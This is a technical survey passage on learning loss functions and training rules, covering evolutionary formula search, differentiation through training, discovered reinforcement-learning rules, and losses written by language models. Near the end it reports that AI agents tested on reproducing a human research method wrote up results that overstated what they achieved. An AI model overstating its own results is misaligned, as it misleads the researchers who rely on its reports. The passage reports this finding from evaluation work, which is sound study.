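| EvoMAL | Any formula from 12 operators, and its coefficients | 2 to 67 hours on one processor for image tasks |
| TaylorGLO | Eight coefficients | 448 shortened runs on MNIST |
| Adaptive Loss Alignment | A weight for each pair of classes | One training run, by default with ten networks in parallel |
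| Streeter's method | Weights on fixed components | About ten full runs |

Searching over whole formulas now takes much less processor time than it did with GLO, which Raymond and colleagues estimate took about 171 days on CIFAR-10. But someone who only needs to balance a few known terms has little reason to run such a search.

People can inspect a written formula before they use it, which they can't do with a controller or a neural copy of a metric. Anyone can plot Baikal and see that it penalises high confidence. Raymond and colleagues sorted EvoMAL's classification losses into three groups: close relatives of cross-entropy, losses that give little weight to easy examples, and losses that, like Baikal, penalise confident correct answers. They also found that complicated formulas usually performed worse than simple ones.

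Not every evolved formula is easy to interpret. One of the box-position losses from CSE-Autoloss is

(3eu + 12e + 3i + 3u + 18) / (−3eu + iu + u² − 15e + 5i + 5u)

where i is the area that the two boxes share, u their combined area and e the area of the smallest box that encloses both. Its purpose is hard to guess. Still, a reader can see that it adds plain numbers to areas, so its value depends on the units in which the program measures the boxes. A neural loss could hide the same flaw.

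The benchmarks are dated. Networks trained with cross-entropy already classified 99% of MNIST correctly when GLO began, and the networks in these studies have at most tens of millions of parameters, while large language models have billions. Nobody can afford thousands of full training runs at that size, so a search would have to rely on much smaller trials, which Morgan and Hougen found unreliable even for image networks. Meng and Pei's search avoids this expense by training no classifier, but it gives up the main attraction of trial-based search, which is selecting losses by the real metric.

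## The case for learning losses by gradients through training

Each trial in an evolutionary search yields only a score for the trained network. The score reflects how well the candidate loss worked but doesn't show which coefficients to raise or lower. A few hundred trials are enough to tune eight coefficients. But a loss that takes the form of a small neural network can have nearly 2,000 weights, and tuning them this way would take far longer.

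Gradient methods get more information from each trial because training is a calculation. If every step is differentiable, a program can calculate how the trained model's score would change if any weight in the loss changed slightly, so one short training run gives a slope for every weight. This is called unrolled differentiation because the program writes out the training steps as one long formula and differentiates all of it.

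### Differentiating through one training step

Bechtle, Grefenstette and colleagues (2019), in *Meta Learning via Learned Loss*, derived the method for a loss that is a neural network, but the mathematics is the same for any differentiable loss. One step of training on the learned loss L_φ gives

θ_new = θ − α ∇_θ L_φ(θ)

The outer objective M then scores θ_new. M does not contain φ, but φ affects the training gradient, which affects θ_new, which affects M. By the chain rule,

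slope of M in φ = (how M changes with θ_new) × (how θ_new changes with φ)

The starting parameters and the learning rate α do not depend on φ, so the second factor is −α times the rate at which the training gradient changes with φ. The outer loop takes a small gradient descent step on φ, resets the model and repeats.

As an example, a model has a single parameter θ and outputs its value. θ starts at 0, the target is 1, the learned loss is φ(θ − 1)², and the learning rate α is 0.1. The training gradient is 2φ(θ − 1), which is −2φ at the start, so one step gives θ_new = 0.2φ. With φ = 1, θ moves to 0.2.

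Suppose the outer objective is the squared error, which is now (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64. Its derivative with respect to θ_new is 2 × (0.2 − 1) = −1.6, and the derivative of θ_new with respect to φ is 0.2. The slope in φ is their product, −0.32, so raising φ lowers the error. With an outer learning rate of 1, φ becomes 1.32, and the next model reaches θ_new = 0.264 with an error of 0.54.

AlignedHPO, the method that tuned a loss with a smoothed AUC, relies on essentially the same product.

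### Why accuracy fails again in the outer loop

Now let the outer objective be accuracy, and count any output above 0.5 as correct.

| φ | θ after one step | Squared error | Slope of squared error in φ | Correct? | Slope of accuracy in φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.64 | −0.32 | No | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.36 | −0.24 | No | 0 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.16 | −0.16 | Yes | 0 |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.04 | −0.08 | Yes | 0 |

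An evolutionary search that happened to try φ = 3 would keep it because it works, but a gradient method starting at φ = 1 would never move, since nearby values such as 0.9 and 1.1 also give wrong answers.

Backpropagating through training requires a useful gradient from the outer objective, so accuracy is unsuitable there for the same reason it is unsuitable as a training loss. Supervised versions of this approach usually use cross-entropy instead, so the outer loop searches for a loss that lowers cross-entropy quickly. Accuracy influences the result only indirectly, for example when researchers use it to choose among finished losses.

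Another option is to smooth the metric. *Learning to Teach with Dynamic Loss Functions* (2018) trains a "teacher" network to supply the loss for a "student" model. Its outer objective is a smoothed version of the metric, such as the expected accuracy that İrsoy tried as a loss. Backpropagating through the student's training then gives the gradient for the teacher. In the example above, replacing the cutoff at 0.5 with a sigmoid with a temperature of 0.1 gives accuracy a slope of about 0.09 at φ = 1, so φ would rise. At a temperature of 0.01, though, the slope is effectively zero, the same trade-off as with Smooth-AP.

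### What a neural loss can learn

Bechtle and colleagues called their method ML³. They used a loss network with two hidden layers of 40 units, which takes the target and the model's prediction and outputs a loss value.

In the first supervised experiment, models had to fit sine curves. The outer loop learned a loss on one curve, using squared error as the outer objective. New models then trained with this loss on ten curves of different heights and positions. In the second experiment, models had to sort images of digits into two classes. The outer objective was cross-entropy, and there was one problem for meta-training and four for testing. In both experiments, models trained on the learned loss did better than models trained directly on the outer objective for the same number of steps.

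So a loss found with cross-entropy in the outer loop can train a model better than cross-entropy does. The outer loop optimises progress on cross-entropy, and the best direction for an update is not always the steepest one. But both losses used a learning rate of 0.001, and a learned loss can make larger updates by being steeper, as φ did in the example, so the comparison does not show how much of the benefit a higher learning rate would have brought.

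The outer objective can also include information that will not be available after meta-training. Bechtle and colleagues generated data from the curve sin(νx) and trained a model sin(ωx) to recover the frequency ν. Squared error has many local minima on this task, and gradient descent can end up in the wrong one. During meta-training they knew the true frequency, so they used (ω − ν)² as the outer objective. The loss network still received only the curve's values and the model's predictions, but it learned a loss with a single minimum. When they used squared error in the outer loop instead, the learned loss could still leave the model stuck.

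They did something similar with two simulated robots, training a network to predict the forces needed for a movement. When a simulator supplied the robots' true inertia during meta-training, the learned loss gave the best predictions on both robots. Without the inertia data, the learned loss was the worst option on one robot. On the other, it sped up training but performed the same as squared error by the end.

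These are small problems with one or a few related tasks. Raymond and colleagues later compared ML³ with their own method, EvoMAL, on standard datasets. ML³ had a lower error rate than cross-entropy on ten of 13 classification tasks. On a LeNet-5 network for MNIST, for example, it cut the error from 2.03% to 1.35%. But it did worse than squared error on all three tasks that involved predicting quantities:

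| Dataset | Training on squared error | ML³ | EvoMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.383 | 0.428 | 0.357 |
| Boston house prices | 0.130 | 0.247 | 0.131 |
| California house prices | 0.233 | 0.244 | 0.172 |

The figures are squared errors on test data, and squared error was also the outer objective. ML³ still did worse, so the problem came from the search or the form of the loss rather than from a mismatch with the metric.

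### Cross-entropy for tuning, error rate for selection

EvoMAL uses the same chain rule to tune the coefficients of its evolved formulas.

To make a formula tunable, Raymond and colleagues put a weight on each connection in its tree. The tree for t × log(p), for instance, becomes

(φ₁t) × (φ₂ log(φ₃p))

with every weight starting close to 1. In this small tree the weights only rescale the loss, but in a larger one they change the balance between its terms. The program then takes 250 outer steps. In each one, it trains a freshly reset model for a single step, calculates the cross-entropy of the result, and adjusts the weights by the chain rule. This is Bechtle and colleagues' procedure with an evolved formula in place of the neural network.

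The 500-step trial then sets the formula's fitness. It needs no gradient, so it can use the error rate. In the one-parameter example, the tuning stage would raise φ because that lowers the squared error, and the selection stage would distinguish a loss with φ = 3, which gets the answer right, from one with φ = 1, which does not.

The metric can therefore be used to choose between tuned formulas, but not to adjust their coefficients. If the coefficients that are best for cross-entropy are poor for the error rate, EvoMAL can only switch to another formula, which may not do better. Even so, EvoMAL had a lower error than ML³ on all 13 classification tasks and all three other tasks.

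Tuning evaluates a formula after one training step and selection evaluates it after 500, so selection can reject a formula whose coefficients only speed up the start of training.

### Why looking only a few steps ahead misleads the search

A full training run may have 100,000 steps. Unrolling all of them is impractical because the program normally has to store the intermediate results of every step, and because each update of φ would need another full run. Some methods avoid the storage but still need the full runs.

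Unrolling for many steps also weakens the signal. In the one-parameter example with φ = 1, the derivative of θ with respect to φ is 0.20 after one step, 0.41 after five, 0.06 after 20 and 0.0002 after 50. By then the model has nearly reached the target, and it would have done so with a slightly different φ too.

Most researchers therefore unroll a few steps, and Bechtle and colleagues found that updating the loss after every step worked best. But the best loss for the next few steps may be bad for the rest of training. *Understanding Short-Horizon Bias in Stochastic Meta-Optimization* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) analysed this problem for learning rates, where the cause is easiest to see.

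Suppose a model has two parameters, a and b, and its loss is 0.5a² + 0.005b², which is lowest when both are 0. Training starts with a at 0 and b at 10. Each step uses only a few examples, which adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the gradient for a. The table compares two learning rates.

| Learning rate | Average loss after 1 step | Average loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
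| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.17 |

The higher rate looks worse at first because the noise pushes a away from its best value. But the loss is very shallow in the direction of b, so the lower rate has barely moved b after 1,000 steps, while the higher rate has brought it almost to zero. Reducing the rate at that point would remove most of the remaining loss, which comes from the noise in a. An outer loop that evaluates only one step ahead doesn't account for this later progress, so it selects the lower rate.

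Wu and colleagues studied a version with 1,000 parameters. When they chose the learning rate and momentum (which carries part of each update over into the next) to minimise the loss at step 250, the final loss was 4.25. When they chose them at each step to minimise the loss one step later, the final loss was 63.86, worse than the 42.19 they got with the best fixed settings. They also proved that for simple gradient descent the bias disappears if the loss is equally steep and equally noisy in every direction. It also disappears if there is no noise. Neural network training rarely meets either condition.

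The effect was just as strong in a real network. On MNIST, they tuned a schedule for lowering the learning rate, using outer objectives with horizons from 100 to 20,000 steps. After 20,000 steps of training, the training loss was more than 1,000 times as high with the 100-step schedule as with the 20,000-step schedule. The difference in error rate was smaller, but the network with the 100-step schedule was clearly undertrained.

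Doubling a loss has the same effect on simple gradient descent as doubling the learning rate, so a learned loss can inherit this bias through its scale alone. Its shape can also be biased. Heavy penalties for bad mistakes help early in training, when the network makes many of them, but later they may give too much weight to a few mislabelled examples.

### Updating the loss and the model together

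*Meta-Learning Adaptive Loss Functions* (Raymond, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a somewhat longer horizon would help, using ML³ to find losses for AllCNN-C, a CIFAR-10 network. The error rate was 10.15% when looking one step ahead and 9.74% when looking 20 steps ahead, a difference smaller than the spread between runs. Twenty steps is only 0.02% of the full training run.

Their answer, Adaptive Loss Function Learning (AdaLFL), lets the loss change during training. It first runs ML³ for 2,500 outer steps to get a reasonable starting loss. The main training run then repeats two updates:

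1. The model takes one step on the current loss.
2. The program calculates the updated model's cross-entropy on validation data and takes one step on the loss by the chain rule.

The model is never reset during this run, so the loss can change to suit each stage of training. The loss network also has a new design, because the ML³ version tended to produce large flat regions where severe and mild mistakes got the same loss.

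They compared AdaLFL with ordinary training, a fixed ML³ loss, and a control that used the same two-step procedure to adapt only the learning rate. The table shows test error rates averaged over ten runs.

| Dataset and network | Cross-entropy | Fixed learned loss (ML³) | Learned learning rate only | AdaLFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, LeNet-5 | 1.25% | 0.94% | 0.97% | 0.91% |
| CIFAR-10, VGG-16 | 10.36% | 10.24% | 9.66% | 9.03% |
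| CIFAR-10, AllCNN-C | 10.30% | 10.15% | 6.72% | 8.35% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 8.71% | 8.83% | 8.66% | 7.88% |
| CIFAR-10, SqueezeNet | 12.26% | 11.62% | 11.73% | 10.83% |
| CIFAR-100, Wide ResNet | 30.46% | 31.08% | 22.88% | 26.68% |
| House numbers, Wide ResNet | 5.12% | 5.00% | 3.67% | 4.41% |

AdaLFL beat cross-entropy and the fixed loss on every task, including five not in the table. On the harder image tasks, the fixed loss was barely better than cross-entropy and sometimes worse, so adapting the loss helped.

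In the control, changing only the learning rate during training worked better than changing the whole loss on three of the tasks, including the two with the largest gains. Raymond and colleagues suggest that the fixed learning rates they took from earlier studies were poor for these tasks. If so, the cross-entropy baseline was too weak, and other results from the same group support this. None of the runs in the table used a schedule to lower the learning rate. In the EvoMAL study, which used different training settings, ordinary cross-entropy had a lower error rate than AdaLFL on all five combinations of CIFAR dataset and network that appear in both studies.

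AdaLFL updates its loss during training instead of using one fixed loss throughout, but each update still accounts for only one step ahead. Wu and colleagues had already tested adapting learning rates and momentum during training, with a horizon of five steps. The learning rate quickly fell to a very low value, and progress became very slow. Some of AdaLFL's losses became flat late in training, which also stops the model from learning. Raymond and colleagues see this as a form of early stopping that can reduce overfitting, but they acknowledge that it can end training too soon.

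Adapting the learning rate failed for Wu and colleagues but succeeded here, possibly because they optimised the short-term objective much more thoroughly. They made 100 outer updates for every ten training steps, whereas AdaLFL and its control make one per training step. Wu and colleagues warned that a weak outer loop can perform well by accident, because it stops before it reaches the bad settings that score well on its objective. If that happened here, a better optimiser in AdaLFL's outer loop could make the results worse.

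The extra updates make training much slower. Training ResNet-18 on one graphics processor took 8.4 hours with AdaLFL and 1.8 hours with cross-entropy, and the CIFAR-100 network took 50.5 hours instead of 8.8. Updating the loss less often would shorten training. Most of the learned losses changed smoothly, and many stabilised well before training ended.

### How reinforcement learning gets a gradient from the real score

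In reinforcement learning, an agent chooses actions in an environment, such as a game, and receives rewards. The measure of success is the return, which is the total reward, usually with later rewards counting less. The game's scoring program has no gradient, but policy-gradient methods can still estimate the slope of the average return from sampled rewards.

This supplies the missing factor in the chain rule. Suppose the one-parameter model from earlier now gives the right answer with probability θ and earns a reward of 1 when it does. At φ = 1, one training step brings θ to 0.2. The estimator multiplies each reward by the slope of log θ, which is 1/0.2 = 5. One answer in five earns the reward, so these products average 1. Multiplying that average by 0.2, the rate at which θ_new changes with φ, gives 0.2 as the slope of the expected reward with respect to φ. The slope is positive, so the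 outer loop raises φ, and it does this without differentiating the reward.

Bechtle and colleagues used this estimator to learn losses for a simulated arm that reaches for a target and a four-legged robot that runs to one. On average, new agents trained on the learned losses reached 80% of the target performance with a fifth of the experience needed by PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. The losses also worked for agents with more or fewer layers than the meta-training agents had.

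They also tried getting the gradient by training a neural network to predict how the environment responds to actions, then differentiating through that network. This resembles learning a copy of the metric, and an inaccurate model of the environment could mislead the outer loop in the same way. The approach worked on two simple movement tasks. A loss learned from targets on one side of a plane also guided a moving point to targets on the other side.

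### Learned Policy Gradient

In most reinforcement learning algorithms, the loss trains both the agent's choice of actions and a value function, which predicts how much reward will follow from the current situation. The agent learns from the difference between predicted and actual reward, and it improves each prediction using later ones, which is called bootstrapping. Earlier work on learned losses for agents left the value function to human designers.

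Oh, Hessel and colleagues (2020), in *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, had the outer loop find this part as well. In their system, Learned Policy Gradient (LPG), the agent outputs its action probabilities π and a list of 30 numbers, y, to which the designers gave no meaning. A second network, the meta-network, reads a stretch of the agent's experience from the end to the beginning. For each moment it outputs a number π̂ and a target list ŷ, and the agent's parameters move in the direction

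π̂ ∇log π(a) − c ∇KL(y, ŷ)

where a is the action the agent took, KL measures how far y is from its target, and c is a constant. A positive π̂ makes the action more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. In the ordinary policy gradient, the return takes the place of π̂.

At first the 30 numbers are useless. They can help only if the meta-network learns both what is worth predicting and how to use the predictions when it sets π̂. Its inputs are rewards, the ends of episodes, the probability of the chosen action and the agent's predictions. Because they don't include the screen or the list of possible actions, the meta-network can train agents for completely different environments.

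The outer loop trained many agents in parallel and adjusted the meta-network to increase their returns, using the policy gradient and the chain rule. Limited memory meant it could backpropagate through only a few agent updates at a time. Training was also unstable, so Oh and colleagues needed several penalties to keep the targets from becoming extreme and had to adapt the learning rate to each environment.

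Oh and colleagues used 15 toy environments, mostly small grids where the agent collects objects. LPG did better than A2C, a standard hand-designed algorithm, on most of them. A version of LPG with an ordinary value function did much worse than the full one, so the freedom to choose what to predict mattered. They also found that a small network could recover the true value function from the 30 numbers almost as well as from a standard method's predictions. The outer loop had evidently produced a richer form of value function that also covered shorter time horizons.

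They then used the finished rule to train agents on Atari video games, which were not used in meta-training. The agents beat human scores on 14 games. LPG was still weaker than A2C overall, but its results improved as the number of toy environments grew.

### DiscoRL

Researchers at Google DeepMind (Oh, Kemaev et al., 2025) followed up on that trend with much harder environments and far more computing power. Their system, DiscoRL, appeared in *Nature*. Its agents output action probabilities π and two sets of predictions without preset meanings. The first, y, depends on the current situation, and the second, z, depends on both the situation and a possible action. The agents also make two predictions with meanings fixed by the designers, including the value of each action.

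The meta-network reads a short stretch of an agent's outputs and rewards and produces targets for π, y and z. The agent's loss is then

D(π̂, π) + D(ŷ, y) + D(ẑ, z) + terms for the two fixed predictions

where D measures the distance between a target and the agent's output. In ML³ the network outputs the loss itself. Here people chose the distance formula, and the meta-network decides what the agent should move toward. This gives it more freedom than it may seem, because a target can depend on the agent's later predictions, which makes bootstrapping possible.

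The meta-network starts with random weights, so the first agents learn almost nothing useful. A large population of agents shares the meta-network, each playing in its own environment. After a series of agent updates, the program estimates the gradient of each agent's return with respect to that agent's parameters, backpropagates this gradient through the updates to the meta-network's weights, and averages the result over the population. It uses this average to improve the meta-network, which the agents then use for their next updates.

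The first version, Disco57, was learned on 57 Atari games. According to *[Paper Notes] Discovering state-of-the-art reinforcement learning algorithms* (2026), a summary of the study, this took 128 agents and 1,024 of Google's TPUv3 processor cores 64 hours. The best rule appeared after about 600 million steps of play per game, roughly as much as three ordinary experiments on each. Agents trained with the finished rule averaged 13.86 on the same games, higher than with any hand-designed rule in the comparison. On this scale, 0 is random play and 1 is a human player. The average leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the results so that a few extreme games cannot dominate it.

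The discovered predictions often rose sharply before a large reward and carried information about how random the agent's future choices would be, so they were not simply another value function. Altering later predictions changed the current targets, which showed that the meta-network had learned its own form of bootstrapping.

DiscoRL's Atari score comes from the games used to find its rule, although the rule also did well in other environments. Within those games, the score is the best evidence that gradients through training can improve the measure people care about, because the outer loop optimised the game score itself rather than cross-entropy as a substitute. Finding a single rule took about 65,000 core-hours, and people still designed the agent's network, the distance formula and the two fixed predictions.

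## The case for losses written by language models

DiscoRL's rule is a neural network, and nobody can read it as a formula. A language model can write a loss as a few lines of code with an explanation attached, and its training data already contain most of the losses that people have published. The search is a loop:

1. A program sends the language model a description of the task, with some known losses and their scores.
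2. The language model proposes a new loss and writes it as code.
3. The program checks that the code runs, trains a model with it and measures the result.
4. The program adds the code and its score to the prompt and asks for another proposal.

A language model can propose the candidate losses in a trial-based search. As with evolution, the metric doesn't have to be differentiable. But evolution edits formulas at random, so many of its candidates are useless. If most of a language model's proposals are sensible, the search can succeed with far fewer trials.

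### DiscoPOP

Lu, Holt and colleagues (2024) ran the first well-known search of this kind in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*. They used OpenAI's GPT-4 to propose losses for preference optimisation, which trains a language model on pairs of answers where people preferred one to the other. The outer objective was the trained model's score on a benchmark where another language model grades its answers.

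Let ρ measure how far training has shifted the model toward the preferred answer. It is the rise in the preferred answer's log-probability since the start of training, minus the rise in the rejected answer's. A standard method, DPO (direct preference optimisation), uses the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−βρ)), where β is a constant. The search replaced this function and left the rest of the method alone. Its best-known result, DiscoPOP, is

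L = (1 − w) log(1 + e^(−βρ)) + w e^(−βρ), where w = 1 / (1 + e^(−βρ/τ))

This loss blends the logistic and exponential losses, both decades old. The weight w shifts from the logistic loss to the exponential loss as ρ rises, and τ sets how abruptly it shifts. The table uses the standard setting, τ = 0.05.

| βρ | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
| −0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| −0.12 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
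| 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 0.50 | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

DPO's loss falls from each row of the table to the next, but DiscoPOP's has a hump just above zero. Every pair starts training at zero, where gradient descent on that pair alone would move it away from the hump and settle at about −0.12. At that point the model slightly favours the answer that people rejected. The pair gets over the hump only if a large step or an update made for other pairs pushes it across.

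This shape also surprised Lu and colleagues, but they found that the loss did consistently well on evaluation tasks outside the search. Like Baikal, it is an unusual function built from ordinary parts. Someone deriving a loss from the theorem of Bartlett and colleagues would not have considered it, because it is not convex and its slope at zero has the wrong sign.

*Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference Optimization* (2024) searches a family of losses with adjustable parameters instead of searching code. It runs the search on simulated robots before applying the result to language models. Each trial therefore takes less compute than in DiscoPOP's search, which scored every candidate on the final task. The two methods change different parts of the loss, so they could be combined.

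### A comparison with evolved networks

Most studies compare their learned losses only with hand-made ones. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, instead compared several ways of learning the same components of reinforcement learning:

- **Evolved networks.** The search adds random noise to a network's weights many times, scores the agents that each version trains, and moves the weights toward the versions that did well. (For LPG, they used gradients through training instead.)
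- **Distillation into a network.** A new network, of the same size or smaller, learns to imitate the evolved one.
- **Distillation into a formula.** Genetic programming looks for a formula that imitates the evolved network.
- **Language-model proposals.** OpenAI's o3-mini suggests code in a loop based on DiscoPOP's, starting from a hand-made algorithm.

Two of the components, LPG and the penalty in PPO that discourages large changes to the agent's behaviour, determine the training objective. The rest are optimisers, which turn gradients into parameter updates. The searches ran either on Ant, a simulated walking robot, or on a set of four simplified Atari games, except for LPG's, which used small grid worlds. The table shows how the proposals from o3-mini performed.

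| Component | Starting algorithm | Result of the proposals |
|---|---|---|
| PPO's penalty, 7 inputs | PPO | Worst method on the search environments, best on new ones |
| Simple optimiser, 8 inputs | Gradient descent | Best on both, by a wide margin |
| OPEN, an optimiser with about 20 inputs | Gradient descent | Failed on both |
| OPEN with a memory of earlier steps | Adam, a standard optimiser | Better than the evolved network on new environments |
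| LPG | None available | Not attempted |

The proposals did well when they stayed close to a good starting point. The new penalties resembled PPO's, which people designed to work on many tasks. o3-mini wrote the best version of OPEN with memory early in the search, and it was very similar to Adam. When o3-mini later tried to use more of the inputs, the results got much worse. In the version without memory, much of the proposed code failed to run, although the prompt gave the meaning, shape and range of every input.

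LPG shows the same dependence more starkly. Its agents make predictions that have no preset meaning, and no published algorithm uses such predictions in the same way, so Goldie and colleagues had no algorithm to put in the first prompt. Learning LPG with gradients through training had not required an existing algorithm to start from.

The proposed optimisers also had the advantage of a learning rate tuned separately for each environment, which the evolved networks lacked. Because of the cost, Goldie and colleagues ran each search only once, so another run could change some of these rankings.

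Distillation into formulas was a poor alternative. It worked adequately for PPO's penalty, but for OPEN it produced almost constant formulas. Two of the formulas for optimisers gave invalid numbers in new environments. Goldie and colleagues conclude that asking a language model is almost always better, provided there is a starting point.

### New rules with the standard parts banned

One response to proposals that stay close to known algorithms is to ban those algorithms. Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, did this in a search over complete update rules. Each candidate was code for a differentiable loss, plus any extra networks that the loss needed. The agent's network and optimiser stayed fixed. The prompts ruled out bootstrapping and value functions that judge the agent's actions.

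The language model replaced the random edits of evolutionary search. 65% of the time, it rewrote one whole component of an existing rule, and otherwise it combined two rules. Small edits had worked in an earlier system for evolving rewards, but here they tended to break the training code. The program was more likely to choose a second parent whose code differed from the first's, because merging near-copies produces more near-copies. When fitness and difference were balanced evenly, the best rule scored between 0.65 and 0.69 on the search's scale from 0 to 1. It scored about 0.50 with fitness alone and 0.56 with difference alone.

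Those scores are for GPT-5.2. The best rules from Claude 4.5 Opus reached only 0.37 to 0.47, so the choice of language model mattered more than this setting.

Sygkounas and colleagues took the best rule from each of the two GPT-5.2 runs, tuned its internal constants for each environment, and compared it with four standard algorithms. The table shows average scores for six of the ten environments. Higher is better, even for negative scores.

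| Environment | Part of the search? | Best standard algorithm | First evolved rule | Second evolved rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MountainCar | Yes | −128.1 | −105.8 | −108.7 |
| LunarLander | Yes | 250.1 | 241.2 | 260.6 |
| HalfCheetah | Yes | 4,989 | 2,408 | 2,104 |
| Swimmer | No | 95.0 | 247.5 | 219.8 |
| Reacher | No | −2.05 | −2.67 | −5.43 |
| Walker2d | No | 4,595 | 1,604 | 1,298 |

On three of the ten environments, at least one evolved rule beat every standard algorithm. On two others, all the rules and algorithms reached the maximum score, and on the remaining five a standard algorithm scored highest. The scores count only the best point in each training run, and the evolved rules often got worse afterwards.

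Both rules learn a model of the environment and use it to look a few steps ahead. The first trains the agent to copy the resulting plans, and the second backpropagates through the predicted steps. Researchers have used both ideas for years, so the ban led GPT-5.2 to draw on a different part of the literature. Sygkounas and colleagues acknowledge that their rules recombine existing mechanisms.

Still, the combination was not arbitrary. Putting a value function back into the first rule lowered its peak scores on all three environments tested (from −105.8 to −122.1 on MountainCar, for example), although results varied less between runs.

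### Training objectives for language models

POISE applies the loop to the training of language models themselves. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from GRPO, the group-based method that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero. They had a preview version of Google's Gemini 3 Pro propose changes to the loss, its penalties, or the advantage, which is the number that sets how strongly training encourages or discourages each sampled answer. They used each candidate to train a mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters on 5,000 problems.

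After each run, Gemini wrote a diagnosis, which POISE stored with the code and scores. POISE also kept some weak candidates as parents, and the best objective descended from one that scored 44.2, below GRPO's 47.8. In 11 of 21 rounds, the strongest later descendant did not come from the highest-scoring parent.

The best of the 63 new objectives, VM-AV-GRPO, scored 52.5. Its most understandable change concerns answers in the wrong format. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and a badly formatted one −1, and a group of eight has one correct, three wrong and four badly formatted answers. The average is −0.375, so the wrong answers are above average and GRPO encourages them. VM-AV-GRPO averages over the four well-formatted answers only, which gives 0.25. The wrong answers are now below average, and the badly formatted ones get a fixed penalty. (The real version also smooths the average.)

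The other change in the name, "analytic variance", is less than it seems. GRPO divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

√(mean of (r − μ)²)

where μ is the average reward. According to the explanation that came with the new objective AV-GRPO, it replaces this with a theoretically grounded quantity that gives rare successes more weight. Its formula is

√(mean of r² − μ²)

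which is the same number. With one correct answer in eight and rewards of 0 and 1, both are 0.33. The only difference is a minimum value for the divisor. AV-GRPO's parent had switched to a standard deviation over the whole batch, so the "new" scaling mostly restored what GRPO already did. AV-GRPO also had a stricter format penalty and a lower weight on randomness, and Xia and colleagues credit the package as a whole for its score of 50.9.

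The size of the improvement is uncertain as well. The score is a weighted average of six benchmarks, and 3.3 of the 4.6 points gained come from one of them, a 2025 competition with 30 problems. The trained model solved 13 of these at least once in 32 attempts, compared with eight for GRPO. POISE used this score to choose parents, and 52.5 is the highest of 64 noisy results. Fewer than half of the new objectives beat GRPO, and the worst scored 14.1.

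A better argument for language models is that people can steer the search in plain words. Xia and colleagues asked for objectives that shorten the model's answers without losing accuracy. Six of the ten resulting objectives shortened the answers, and four of those also scored higher than GRPO. The best cut the average length from 474 words to 336 and scored 51.7. It rewards brevity only in correct answers, and mainly on problems the model usually solves. With a formula search, someone would first have had to turn this request into a fitness function.

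### One loss, line by line

In *Procedural Generation of Algorithm Discovery Tasks in Machine Learning*, Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce DiscoGen, a system that generates tasks for research agents, such as writing a loss for a given kind of model. They tested agents built on the open models DeepSeek-V3.2, Devstral 2 and GPT-OSS 120B. One of the tasks was language modelling, where a network scores every possible next token (a word or part of a word). One agent wrote a loss for it whose code has four working parts.

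| Step in the code | Effect | Earlier use |
|---|---|---|
| Subtract 0.1 from the right token's score | The right token needs a bigger lead | Face verification |
| Multiply all scores by 10 | Small leads count for more | The same face-verification method |
| Cross-entropy with label smoothing of 0.05 | The target for the right token is about 95% instead of 100% | Image classification |
| Add 0.01 × the entropy of the unscaled probabilities | Spreading probability over many tokens costs a little | A common regulariser |

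Suppose there are only two tokens, and the correct one leads by 0.3. Ordinary cross-entropy is 0.55. Multiplying the lead by 10 raises it to 3 and reduces the loss to 0.05. The margin then cuts the lead to 2, which raises the loss to 0.13, so training still pushes the network to widen the lead.

In face verification the scores have a fixed range, so a network cannot offset the margin by making all its scores larger. A language model's scores normally have no such limit, so the margin has less effect. Goldie and colleagues add that a margin is usually undesirable in language modelling, because synonyms should get similar scores.

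Because the loss multiplies the network's scores by 10, the network learns scores about a tenth of their normal size. When one of two tokens should have a probability of 90%, the unscaled scores give it only about 55%. Anyone using the network has to apply the same factor, or its predictions will look far too uncertain.

The last two steps conflict, as Goldie and colleagues point out, because label smoothing discourages certainty while the entropy term encourages it. The entropy term is weak, though. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it adds at most 0.11 to the loss.

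Each part is familiar, but the combination and its use on text are new. Goldie and colleagues report that the loss scored close to the best result, both on datasets the agent had seen and on those it had not. However, they picked it by hand as an interesting success, and without results from versions that leave out one part at a time, nobody can tell which lines help.

It was also not typical. When the agents had to write a single component from an empty file, 55% to 71% of attempts produced a valid solution, depending on the model, and the standard components still ranked higher overall. In a separate test on the quicker tasks, DeepSeek-V3.2 succeeded in 92% of attempts when it started from working code and 75% when it started from nothing. The solutions that started from working code often stayed close to it.

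### Asking for an invention

Recombination can be useful, and much human research consists of it, but it doesn't show whether a language model could come up with an idea as good as a recent human one that it has never seen. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested this in October 2026. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), agents tried to match the gains from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Any method that worked as well would count.

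GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, despite using thousands of dollars' worth of computing for experiments. Their write-ups also overstated the results. Two newer models came closer to the human method's gain but did not fully match it. They had already been exposed to the method, so their results are weaker evidence of invention.

This evidence covers one target and a handful of models, and a training method involves more than a loss. The other studies also used older models. o3-mini dates from early 2025, and even GPT-5.2 came well before GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models. As of late 2026, there is good published evidence that language models can improve a known objective, but little that they can invent one.

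### Cost and readability

Using a language model to write the code costs very little. In DiscoGen, the model usually costs between $0.10 and $0.50 per task, and Goldie and colleagues spent about $1,600 on model access for the whole project. They also used about 35,000 GPU hours, mostly to train the candidates. This approach can therefore only save compute over older searches if it needs fewer candidates or shorter training runs.

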